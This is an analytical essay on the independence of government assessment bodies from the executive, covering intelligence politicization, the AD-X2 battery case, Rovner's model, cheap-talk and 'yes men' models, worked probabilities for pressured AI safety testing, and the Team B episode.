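# How far government technical assessment bodies can stay independent of the executive that directs them

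## What assessment bodies do and what independence means

An assessment body is a public body whose staff produce findings of fact or forecasts for decision-makers but do not make the decisions themselves. Its main reader is usually the executive, meaning the president or ministers and the departments and offices that answer to them. The executive usually sets the body's tasks, pays its staff, appoints its head and has some say in what it publishes. An executive that dislikes a finding therefore has several ways to penalize whoever produced it.

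In the early 1950s this happened at the US National Bureau of Standards, a laboratory inside the Department of Commerce. Its scientists tested AD-X2, an additive that its maker advertised as extending the life of car batteries. TIME reported in spring 1953 that they had tested it three times and found it worthless each time. Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, charged that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", and in March 1953 he dismissed its director, Allen Astin. Martin writes in *Acid Test* that Weeks saw the verdict as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership at the bureau. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated that April, states on its cover that only the Department of Commerce may release it to the public.

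Weeks backed down after dozens of scientific organizations censured him, and Astin stayed until 1969. Weeks had also asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review. Its eleven-man committee called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that the additive had no merit, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Weeks had gone after the director's job rather than the test results, which stood throughout. It helped Astin a good deal that the dispute was about batteries, because outsiders could settle it by examining the data.

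Not every assessor has that protection. Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments can do and intend to do, largely from secret evidence. They typically produce estimates, such as how far Iran has got with a nuclear programme. Official statisticians and forecasters measure conditions in their own country and project how they will change, as when a statistical office publishes the monthly unemployment rate. The newest kind of assessment body dates from 2023 and tests AI models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* notes that the American one has published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models. Much of the vocabulary for discussing all three kinds of assessor comes from intelligence, where the disputes have been loudest.

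### The path of an assessment

An assessment passes through five steps, and the executive can influence each of them.

1. Question: somebody decides what the assessors will look into, and can word the question so that it has only one useful answer, or never ask it.
2. Evidence and judgment: assessors collect data and reach a conclusion, while officials can withhold information or let it be known which conclusion they would like.
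3. Review: colleagues, managers and other agencies check the draft, and a manager can hold an unwelcome draft to a stricter standard than a welcome one.
4. Release: somebody decides who may read the result and when, and can delay it, classify it or publish the convenient half.
5. Use: decision-makers act on the finding, or they ignore it, however sound it is.

In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, Robert Gates, who ran the analytical side of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1982 to 1986 and later the whole agency, writes that policymakers ask carefully phrased questions, sometimes withhold information, broaden or narrow the issue to suit themselves, and on rare occasions try to intimidate analysts. He was defending his own agency's record, so his assurance that analysts withstood this pressure should be treated with some caution. His account of how often policymakers use each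 method is more useful, because he had little to gain from admitting that the subtler ones are routine.

Review is meant to protect a finding, but whoever writes the rules of review can also use them to steer the result. American intelligence agencies are supposed to coordinate their views and separate clear data from uncertain probabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a well-known textbook on intelligence, counts the use of procedural rules to influence output as a distinct type of politicization, according to a summary in War on the Rocks.

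### Politicization and pressure

Politicization means shaping an assessment to fit a policy preference, whether the policymaker's or the assessor's. The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines it in nearly the same way in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. He warns that applying the word to every contact between analysts and policymakers makes it useless, since the two have to work together daily for the analysis to serve any purpose. Richard Betts, another scholar of the subject, calls it "a fighting word" but also recognizes a milder sense, in which an analyst politicizes a report harmlessly by presenting it in a way that engages the reader's concerns. From here on, this report uses the word in its harmful sense.

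Most of the literature is about leaders pressuring analysts, but analysts can also let their own policy views distort their assessments. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, gives an example. From 1965 to 1970, economists at the CIA insisted that Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. They held to this despite growing evidence against it, until the officers who overthrew Sihanouk in 1970 produced proof of the shipments. A CIA historian later interviewed the surviving participants and found that some had been convinced the US military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia, and were determined not to give it an excuse. President Nixon had suspected this at the time, and said that those responsible for deliberate distortion should be fired. His suspicion had some basis in this case, but Warner cautions that a president's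 complaint is poor evidence by itself, because the people who make such charges usually have an interest in them.

Direct pressure from above is an order, a threat or an edit meant to change a particular finding. Pressure is indirect when officials signal which finding they would welcome without ordering it, for example by asking the same question repeatedly or promoting agreeable colleagues. Bollfrass, in *How does intelligence become politicized?*, reports a sliding scale devised by the scholar Glenn Hastedt. It runs from blunt methods, where an official overrules the analysts and imposes a conclusion, to subtle ones, where the official alters the assumptions behind the analysis or the setting in which people discuss it. Bollfrass remarks that the blunt methods are the ones that get people caught. If so, the known cases overrepresent blunt pressure.

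In anticipatory compliance, which goes beyond indirect pressure, assessors soften or drop a finding without being asked because they expect it to be unwelcome. Lowenthal's list includes a similar case, in which an analyst whose conclusions have repeatedly drawn negative reactions adjusts the next report to avoid another. The official who reacted badly may never have intended this. He may have thought the earlier reports were poor, and sometimes he will have been right.

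### Altering, suppressing and disregarding a finding

Someone can alter an unwelcome finding, so that the text no longer reports what the assessors concluded, or suppress it, so that the text is intact but the intended readers never see it. The decision-maker can also read the finding and disregard it. Accounts of political interference often fail to distinguish these three cases, though each requires different proof.

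An investigator needs the earlier draft, or a witness who saw it, to establish that somebody altered a finding. Suppression leaves a finished report that outsiders have not read. They learn of it from a leak or an inquiry, or they notice that reports have stopped appearing, as members of Congress did in August 2026 after the American AI testers stopped publishing theirs. Such a gap is weak evidence of suppression, since a body may also stop publishing because it has lost its staff. Disregard is the easiest to document, because the finding and the decision can both be on record. Anticipatory compliance is the hardest to document, because the missing sentence may never have been in any draft.

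In Gates's experience, policymakers usually ignore intelligence they dislike. Sometimes they call it incomplete or incompetent, and occasionally they call it cooked. In 21 years, he had never heard anyone call an assessment cooked when they agreed with it.

A leader does not wrong the assessors by disregarding a finding, since he is entitled to weigh other things and will answer for the result. William Webster, as director of the CIA, told policymakers that estimates could be "ignored, or torn up, or thrown away, but they may not be changed." The scholar Michael Handel, quoted in World Politics Review's *The Recent Past and Future of Intelligence Politicization*, held that a statesman may hear his advisers out and then overrule them, but goes wrong when he uses his authority to make sure that he receives only information that agrees with him. Handel's test is stricter than Webster's because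 a leader can fail it without changing any document.

In practice the categories blur, as in the secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. Gates presented the affair as a case of disregard. He said that no CIA expert believed in 1985 that Iran was losing its war with Iraq, that no CIA publication claimed it, and that officials with their own agenda misused or ignored what the agency had written. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a 1985 CIA estimate on Soviet influence in Iran, which analysts had hotly disputed, encouraged President Reagan to approve the sales. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, later accused the CIA's director, William Casey, of cooking intelligence to suit his policy. Gates, who had approved the estimate, conceded that parts of it were inaccurate but maintained that the mistakes were honest. Officials may therefore have ignored sound analysis and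 also relied on an estimate that someone had deliberately distorted. An outsider cannot establish whether the estimate was distorted without seeing the drafts.

### How close assessors should stand to policy

If assessors come under pressure through contact with policymakers, the obvious remedy is to limit that contact. American intelligence officers have argued about this remedy since the 1940s, and the same argument applies to any body that tests or measures things for a government.

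Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. In 1945 the State Department took over the branch, some 1,500 people, and then spread its researchers among the regional policy bureaus, where they worked directly for the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* sets out the book's argument. Kent thought that when analysts work for policy officials, their bosses use them as extra operational staff or occupy them with trivial questions, and research standards slip. He thought good administration could at least partly cure these problems. But he saw no cure for the skewing of analysis to fit the boss's wishes and fears, so he wanted analysts to have a separate organization.

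He wanted intelligence close enough to policy to get guidance, but not so close that analysts gave up their "objectivity and integrity of judgement." He thought too much distance was the greater danger. Later in his career he leaned the other way, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent their time among policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth."

The philosopher Willmoore Kendall, who had briefly been an intelligence analyst, attacked the book in a review the same year. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, and saw their job as reading it out. Kendall wanted them to tell elected leaders which factors in a situation the United States could influence, and how. Few people took this up at the time, but Gates revived a version of it in the 1980s. He had served on the White House's National Security Council staff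 and had noticed that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to spell out what it implied for American policy, and said analysts could be neither relevant nor timely unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Davis, who was teaching experienced CIA analysts in those years, recalls that his students regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates.

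Kent and Gates agreed more than their followers suggested. Both wanted analysts to seek guidance, and both assumed that the CIA would belong to no policy department. They disagreed about what would keep an analyst honest once he was in daily contact with people who wanted a particular answer. Kent relied on a separate organization, while Gates relied heavily on Congress as a second reader. In 1986 the CIA sent Congress about 5,000 reports, which members of both parties could compare with the administration's claims, and Gates considered this one of the agency's surest guarantees of objectivity.

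A second reader guards against a changed text, but much less against a loaded question. After the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II, officials in Washington were eager to find Soviet involvement. According to The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*, Gates ordered a paper that would gather as much evidence as possible of Soviet involvement and never asked for one making the opposite case. A senator could find every sentence in such a paper properly sourced and still see only one side. In 1991 several CIA analysts accused Gates of stifling dissent and distorting estimates. He denied it in detail but acknowledged a perception of politicization in some areas.

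Kent's remedy also has a drawback. An assessment body with no contact with its readers would feel no pressure from them, but it would not know what they needed to know. Any workable arrangement gives up some insulation to be more useful, and how much it gives up can differ at each of the five steps. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. A body may choose its own methods but have no control over its questions, or reach its judgments freely but need a minister's permission to publish them.

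Independence can also be formal or practical, and a body can have one without the other. Formal independence is protection written into law or rules, covering appointment, removal, budget, tasking and publication. Practical independence is whether the body in fact produces and releases unwelcome findings. Astin had little formal protection, since a new Secretary could dismiss him within weeks of taking office, yet his bureau had failed AD-X2 three times. By contrast, Congress wrote into the National Security Act in 1992 that intelligence analysis should be independent of political considerations, ten years before the estimate on Iraq's weapons that became the best-known subject of the debate.

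### Two bodies that test AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to Astin's bureau. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026, when its initials became CAISSI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They try to do some of this testing before a model's public release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in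 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Companies hand over their models voluntarily, and neither body can block a release. The White House finished a framework for this voluntary sharing in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI also had no founding statute that summer, though a House committee advanced a bill in June to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

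## Why leaders press their assessors and what a pressed report is worth

In his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) argues that leaders press their assessors because they need the intelligence estimate to persuade somebody else. Pressing assessors takes effort and risks a scandal, and a leader who merely dislikes a finding can disregard it. He usually has advisers of his own who will tell him something else.

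### Public commitment and opposition at home

In Rovner's account, the pressure on assessors starts when a leader commits himself in public to a contested policy. Before then, he can quietly adjust to an unwelcome estimate. Afterwards, he looks irresolute if he changes course and irrational if he carries on against the known views of his own experts.

A leader who has committed to a policy has reason to press his assessors only if he also faces what Rovner calls a critical constituency, meaning any domestic group that can damage the policy or end his career. Voters can remove him, a legislature can cut the budget or refuse to ratify a treaty, and his own party can back a rival. A small single-issue group can also do a lot of harm, because its members will work much harder than everyone else. These groups matter only when they are paying attention and are unhappy. If nobody with any power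 objects to the policy, dissent among the analysts does the leader little harm, even if it leaks.

A leader in both situations at once has to win over sceptics, and it helps to have the government's experts visibly behind him. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because critics cannot check secret evidence and the agencies have a reputation for staying out of party politics. Rovner quotes the scholar Glenn Hastedt, who writes that published intelligence takes on "an oracle quality". Rovner's example is two American assessments that leaked in 2006, one that the US had a weak hold over Iraq's Anbar province and one that the Iraq war was helping terrorists recruit. People had been arguing both points in public for months, but they became front-page news because intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusions.

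An honest estimate, however, includes caveats, gaps and disagreements that a leader trying to win support for a policy wants removed. In his interview with SMU, Rovner said that analysts under pressure present their findings with unrealistic confidence even when their information is patchy. A pressed estimate may therefore reach the same conclusion as an honest one and still mislead, because it leaves out how unsure the analysts were.

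Rovner expects leaders to apply direct pressure when their commitment is firm and the opposition is dangerous, because hints take time to work. If the commitment is looser or the opposition is manageable, he expects indirect pressure. If there is no commitment or no opposition, he expects leaders to tolerate an unwelcome estimate or neglect it.

Congress, which Gates valued as a second reader of intelligence, may also give a president more reason to press intelligence agencies. Its members can use their own intelligence briefings to judge his policy, and Bollfrass thinks this makes American agencies especially tempting to pressure.

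Rovner built his model for secret estimates, which a leader can ignore. Other bodies publish findings that people act on directly, as shoppers might with a product test or investors with an inflation figure. Such findings can hurt a minister who ignores them, so the minister may want to change them even without having made a public promise. The model therefore probably understates how often statisticians and testers come under pressure.

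### How Rovner tested the model

Rovner compared three pairs of episodes: the Johnson administration's handling of Vietnam estimates in 1964 and 1967, the Nixon and Ford administrations on the Soviet threat, and the American and British governments on Iraq before the 2003 war. Johnson's officials ignored the analysts in 1964 but pressed them in 1967, so Rovner looked for what had changed. In the other two pairs, quite different governments all applied pressure, so he looked for what they had in common.

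He first had to establish that pressure had occurred, which is difficult because the people responsible have good reason to leave no record. The best evidence is a document showing officials demanding a particular conclusion. Without one, he required independent complaints from several people, not just one aggrieved analyst, as well as a sudden departure from analysts' normal methods and a finished estimate that hid uncertainty or dissent.

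Rovner compared his model with three rival explanations: leaders might press intelligence chiefs they are personally close to, agencies that sit too near the policy offices, or agencies that depend on leaders for money and protection. Most proposals for independence rest on one of these ideas, and Kent's separate organization rests on the second. Rovner found domestic politics a more satisfying explanation than any of them. He argues that leaders who face enough opposition at home will try to manipulate estimates however the agencies are organized.

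He also lists evidence that would count against his model. The most damaging would be a pattern of pressure by leaders who had made no public commitment or who faced no organized opposition. Prominent cases of pressure over obscure or uncontroversial subjects would also weaken the model, as would a finding that blunt pressure is no more common when the political stakes are high. He counts pressure that comes before a commitment only partly against the model, because a leader who is planning an announcement may start pressing beforehand. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the timing harder to use as a test.

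By Rovner's account, the six cases include almost every major American episode of politicization in four decades. They are good evidence of whether commitment and opposition were present whenever leaders applied pressure, but poor evidence of whether the two conditions usually lead to pressure, because the leader left the analysts alone in only one case, Vietnam in 1964. Testing that would require a list of the occasions when a leader had made a promise, faced a hostile legislature and still did not touch the estimates, and nobody compiles one.

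His doubts about organization also concern what leaders attempt. Giving an agency independence and a secure budget may not reduce a president's wish to press it, but it may still help the agency resist the pressure.

### How much a biased speaker can get across

Sceptics know that a leader wants their support, so they will discount what he shows them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of this situation. A sender who knows some fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines as talk where the players' preferences do not depend directly on what the sender says, so lying carries no penalty in itself.

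To put it in terms of government, let the sender be a president who controls the intelligence estimates and the receiver a legislature that sets the defence budget. The size of a foreign threat is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislature chooses spending a. Teaching notes from Duke University (2025) give the simplest version of the payoffs, here with the letters changed:

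- Legislature: −(a − t)²
- President: −(a − (t + b))²

The legislature wants spending to match the threat, while the president wants it higher by an amount b, his bias. Each loses more the further spending is from the level they want.

The president cannot credibly announce the exact value of t. Suppose b is 0.05 and the true threat is 0.40. If the legislature spent whatever figure he announced, he would announce 0.45. Legislators would learn to subtract the difference, he would add more, and they could no longer infer the threat from the exact figure. Crawford and Sobel showed that the president can still credibly say which of several ranges the threat falls in. The legislature then spends the midpoint of that range.

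For this to hold, a president whose t lies exactly on the border between two ranges must not care which one he names. His preferred spending, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra then shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length L and there are N ranges in all, their lengths add up to

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

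L must be greater than zero, so the number of usable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the president has three messages. "Low" covers 0 to 0.13, "medium" covers 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" covers 0.47 to 1. With b = 0.25, even two ranges give exactly 1, which is too much, so there is only one message and the legislature learns nothing from it. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message has no connection with what he knows and the receiver ignores it. Babbling is possible at any level of bias, so the formula gives only the most that can get across. When the two sides want exactly opposite things, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk is never worth more than babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information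 Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

The ranges get wider in the direction of the bias. When this president calls the threat low, which he would rather not do, the legislature learns its size quite precisely, but when he calls it high, the legislature learns only that the threat lies somewhere in about the upper half of possible sizes.

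The president's bias also hurts him. With b = 0.05 and three messages, the legislature's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had no information. The president's average loss is about 0.018. He would do better if he were forced to reveal t exactly. The legislature would then always match spending to the threat, and he would always miss his preferred spending by 0.05, for a loss of only 0.0025. Crawford and Sobel prove a related result: before the sender learns the fact, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most messages.

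### When the boss's opinion is the yardstick

A finding can be distorted before it reaches the leader, even if he sincerely wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this problem, and the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* summarizes the model as follows. A boss needs to know some number X. A subordinate can work to get an estimate S, and the harder he works, the more accurate it is. The boss has his own, rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn the true X, the boss can judge the work only by comparing S with B, so he pays more when the two are close.

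Say that the subordinate submits a report R and loses pay in proportion to (R − B)². If he has no idea what the boss thinks, S is his best guess of B as well as of X, and he reports it honestly. But suppose he has picked up a hint H about the boss's opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. His best report is now a mixture:

R = (1 − w)S + wH

The weight w that the assessor puts on the hint about his boss's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the hint gets clearer. If his own work gives 60, the hint points to 20 and w is 0.5, he reports 40. If he knows the boss's opinion exactly, w is 1 and he reports 20 whatever he found.

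This is anticipatory compliance, and it can mislead the boss. A report of 40 looks like partial confirmation of his estimate of 20, even though half of it reflects that estimate.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, because its workers then stay honest, though they put in less effort. This is one argument for paying civil servants a fixed salary. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That may be right for contracts, but an analyst's reward is often a promotion, which depends on a manager's general impression of him and is difficult to write into a contract.

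Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions known early, although the model implies that a boss should hide his opinion until the report is on his desk. One explanation in the post is that a boss has superiors of his own, who will think less of him if his staff disagree with him. On this explanation, he wants their agreement because he has to show it to his superiors. An elected leader is in much the same position with voters and legislators, which fits Rovner's account.

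*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues that the problem is worst in government, because a ministry full of yes-men doesn't lose money as a firm would. The comment appeared in a journal of the free-market Austrian school of economics, and its argument suits the journal's politics, but it is right that feedback matters. Assessors are judged against the boss's opinion only while nobody can learn the true answer, which is more likely when they are assessing a foreign leader's intentions than when they are testing a battery additive.

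### Pressure on a safety test

How much of a report a reader should still believe depends on how hard the leader presses the assessors and in which direction. Suppose an official body tests AI models, one in five of which is dangerous, and gives each either an adverse finding or an all clear. Without pressure, the body reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe.

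Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The body gives adverse findings to 180 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, to 80 of the safe ones. It clears the other 720 safe models and, by mistake, the other 20 dangerous ones. Of the 740 models it clears, 20 are dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 2.7%. After an adverse finding, the chance of danger is 180 out of 260, or 69.2%.

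If pressure turns half of all adverse findings into clears, regardless of whether they were correct, the original 740 clears gain 90 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. Of the 870 models now cleared, 110 are dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 12.6%. The remaining adverse findings cover 90 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so the chance that a model with an adverse finding is dangerous is still 69.2%.

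In general, if pressure turns a share q of adverse findings into clears, the chance of danger after a clear is

0.2(0.1 + 0.9q) / [0.2(0.1 + 0.9q) + 0.8(0.9 + 0.1q)].

| Share of adverse findings turned into clears | Clears per 1,000 models | Danger after a clear | Danger after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 2.7% | 69.2% |
| One in ten | 766 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| A quarter | 805 | 8.1% | 69.2% |
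| Half | 870 | 12.6% | 69.2% |
| Three quarters | 935 | 16.6% | 69.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 20.0% | No adverse findings |

Pressure to suppress only adverse findings makes a body's clearances less informative but leaves its warnings as informative as before. A dangerous model is nine times as likely as a safe one to receive an adverse finding, and removing half of those findings at random does not change that ratio. Clearances become less reliable because they now include models that failed the test. In the bottom row, the body clears every model, so a reader learns nothing from its reports. Crawford and Sobel's president was also most informative when he spoke against his own interest, for a similar reason.

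The last column holds only if pressure falls equally on correct and mistaken findings, which it may not. Bollfrass notes that uncertain judgments and close calls are easier to manipulate. If pressure removes the weakest adverse findings first, and these are more often mistaken, those that remain deserve more than 69.2% confidence. If officials instead fight hardest over the models with the most alarming results, the remaining findings deserve less.

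### Why a leader can gain from a body he cannot press

Suppose a legislature will let a model into government use only if the chance of danger is below 6%. With an honest assessment body, the leader gets 740 models out of 1,000 accepted. If he changes half of the adverse findings to clearances, he has 870 certificates. But a legislature that knows about the changes accepts none of them, so he loses the 740 he could have had by leaving the testers alone.

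The leader would still be tempted to press his assessors. If he turned only one adverse finding in ten into a clear one, the chance of danger after a clear finding would be about 5%, and the legislature would accept 766 models. But legislators cannot see how often he does this, so as long as they believe the certificates, he gains from turning a few more. Legislators can work this out too, and will start to doubt every certificate. Promising to leave the testers alone does not help him much, because the promise is also cheap talk.

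A leader can solve this problem by giving up the ability to press his assessors. Legislators cannot observe a phone call to the head of a testing body, but they can look up who may dismiss the head, who sets the budget and who decides what to publish. Formal independence is useful to the leader because his critics can check it. It does not settle the matter for them, since a protected head may still want to please him, but it makes the head's reassurances more credible than the leader's own.

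Leaders do not always reason this way, and sometimes they have no cause to. If the legislature would accept a 15% chance of danger, the leader does better by turning half of the findings, because all 870 clears pass. The same is true of a leader who needs to win only one vote. Rovner observes that intelligence becomes less persuasive the more leaders use it for advocacy. But this happens slowly, and much of the loss falls on later governments, so a president seeking support for a war this autumn can use the reputation the agencies built over decades, even if doing so damages it.

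### Unknown pressure and pressure towards alarm

The example assumes a known rate of pressure, but readers never know that rate in practice. If they believe a body is honest when half of its adverse findings have disappeared, they put the chance of danger after a clear at 2.7% when it is really 12.6%. Distrusting an honest body also does harm. Readers who cannot tell whether a body is honest or pressed, and think both equally likely, should put the chance of danger after a clear at 8.1%. Suspicion therefore makes an honest body much less useful to them, even though the body has done nothing wrong.

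Outsiders can learn a little from the record. The honest body issues adverse findings on 26% of models and the pressed one on 13%, so each adverse finding doubles the odds that the body is honest. This is one reason to give weight to practical independence. The overall rate is much harder to interpret. A fall from 26% to 13% might mean that officials have started to interfere, but an honest body would show the same fall if the share of dangerous models had dropped from 20% to just under 4%. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a separate measure of how dangerous the models are, and they would then have little need for the body.

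Leaders can also press for more alarming findings. Rovner found that both the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted more ominous estimates of the Soviet threat, and the governments that pressed their analysts over Iraq wanted the same. If pressure turns half of the clears in the example into adverse findings, the probability of danger after a clear stays at 2.7%, so a clear is as informative as before, but the probability after an adverse finding falls from 69.2% to 30.2%. The assessors' own leanings can also bias findings in either direction without any pressure from a leader.

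A reader therefore has to know what the leader wants before deciding which verdicts to discount. This is easy enough when the leader has promised a war, but harder when one department wants to promote an industry, another wants to restrict it, and both can pressure the testers. If pressure reverses half of the verdicts in each direction, the chance of danger is 20% whether the finding is clear or adverse, so the tests don't help anyone judge the danger.

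## Choosing the question and who answers it

Those calculations assume that officials change a verdict after the assessors have reached it. An executive can often secure the answer it wants earlier, and at less risk, by choosing the assessors and setting their question, assumptions and deadline. Nobody then has to change the report, so an investigator who compares the drafts will find no sign of interference.

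The readers of an assessment can limit what it covers without intending to. In the 1970s the American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet long-range nuclear forces, which set out their agreed judgment and recorded dissents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) notes that the preferences of senior readers had helped to narrow the estimate's scope, and that its discussion of Soviet aims was "too brief to be useful". Critics soon attacked the analysts for misunderstanding those aims. A deadline can have a similar effect, as with the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which members of Congress wanted quickly, before they voted on the war.

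### Asking the same question again

Pillar argues in *The Perils of Politicization* that an agency's output can be biased even if each of its inquiries is scrupulous. He was the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East before the Iraq war, and his main example is the George W. Bush administration's repeated requests for any links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. An agency can investigate only a small fraction of the questions it might. If officials keep asking for evidence of a link, analysts will find more of it and have less time to look for anything else.

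Suppose the files hold 40 reports that hint at cooperation between two parties and 120 that hint at hostility. A policymaker asks three times for signs of cooperation, and each request turns up half of the cooperation reports not yet found, so he receives 20, then 10, then 5. Nobody asks about hostility, and only one in ten of those reports reaches him without a request. He ends up with 35 reports of cooperation and 12 of hostility, nearly three to one in favour of a link, although the files are three to one against it. The analysts have described every report accurately. Pillar thinks it is easy for such a policymaker to conclude that "there really must be something there" and forget that his own interest is why he has so many reports of it.

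Officials can also send one answer back for review but accept the opposite answer immediately. Suppose the testing body from the earlier example has to say whether a link exists, with the same 90% accuracy and one-in-five prior chance. If its first answer is yes, the chance of a link is 69%, as before. Now suppose officials reject every no, up to a limit of five attempts, and stop at the first yes. When there is no link, the chance of getting at least one mistaken yes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A reader who sees only the final yes should therefore put the chance of a link at about 38%. This calculation treats the five attempts as independent. They rarely are, because analysts go back to much the same evidence, which makes a mistaken yes less likely than calculated. But analysts who expect to be asked again have a reason to give in, which makes one more likely.

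To correct for this, a reader would need to know how often officials asked the question and whether anyone asked the opposite one. Instructions about whom to examine need the same check, including CAISI's instruction to test foreign AI models. A list of faults in foreign models means little unless someone has looked as hard for faults in domestic ones. Repeated questioning also wears people down. Pillar believes the arguments over al-Qaeda made analysts less willing to raise doubts about Iraq's weapons, though as a participant he has an interest in that explanation.

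### How the Team B exercise came about

The best-known attempt to change who answers a question began with a reasonable complaint that official American forecasts had underestimated Soviet forces. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, compared a decade of official forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces with what the Soviet Union had deployed. As Rovner recounts, the forecasts were based on the intelligence estimates and gave ranges. In 51 forecasts, the low figure never exceeded the number deployed, and the high figure exceeded it only nine times.

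The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, took up the complaint. In August 1975 it asked President Ford to commission a competing analysis. CIA director William Colby replied that he could not see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies, and Ford shelved the idea.

By the following spring Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking his policy of détente with the Soviet Union. By mid-May Reagan had more committed delegates. Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, a former party chairman. An internal review of ten years of estimates had found that they had a good record on new weapons but had seriously failed to foresee how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. One of Bush's deputies warned him that hardliners on the board wanted intelligence to focus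 on the worst the Soviets could do. Bush approved the exercise on 26 May 1976.

Rovner concludes that the White House allowed it as a gesture to the party's right wing. He admits that the case fits his model imperfectly. Ford met both of the model's conditions for direct pressure, but neither he nor his advisers tried to dictate the result. Rovner argues that Ford held back because he still privately hoped to revive arms control after the election and did not want the estimate to move too far.

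### The panel and its brief

There were three B teams. Two assessed technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet objectives. The board helped pick the members, and Bush assured its chairman that the teams would "conform closely" to the board's suggestions. According to Rovner, all the outside experts were known hawks. Pipes's team included Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham, a persistent critic of the CIA's estimates, and later recruited Paul Nitze, a long-standing critic of détente.

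The team had access to the same classified data as the government's analysts, but its instructions were much looser. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record Pipes telling members on 18 August that the board had given them no fixed definition of their mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. The members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their library of documents would not be ready for another five days. They had certainly begun with a position, though they had not necessarily prejudged the evidence, since several of them had worked on these questions for years.

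The teams had little time. Pipes was due to start drafting on 17 September, a month after the first meeting, and members of the air-defence team complained that there was more data than they could evaluate. Pipes's team still spent much of its effort criticizing a decade of old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new estimate.

The exchanges between the two sides went badly on Soviet objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take on technical questions but little on broader ones. It blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents, and the organizers for choosing a team whose composition predetermined the outcome.

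### What Team B concluded and how the official estimate moved

Pipes's Team B argued that American analysts were guilty of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Americans generally held that neither side could win such a war and that each needed only enough weapons to deter the other. Team B thought that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight and win a nuclear war, wanted to dominate the world, and used détente to obtain Western technology and slow American rearmament.

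Rovner says the report had a dramatic effect on the December 1976 estimate. The estimate still expressed doubt that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States with a first strike, but it said that Soviet planners were seeking a war-winning capability and more freedom to pursue their aims abroad. Dissents moved from the footnotes into the main text, and the one on Soviet objectives was nearly twice as long as the official view. The Senate committee, by contrast, rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees.

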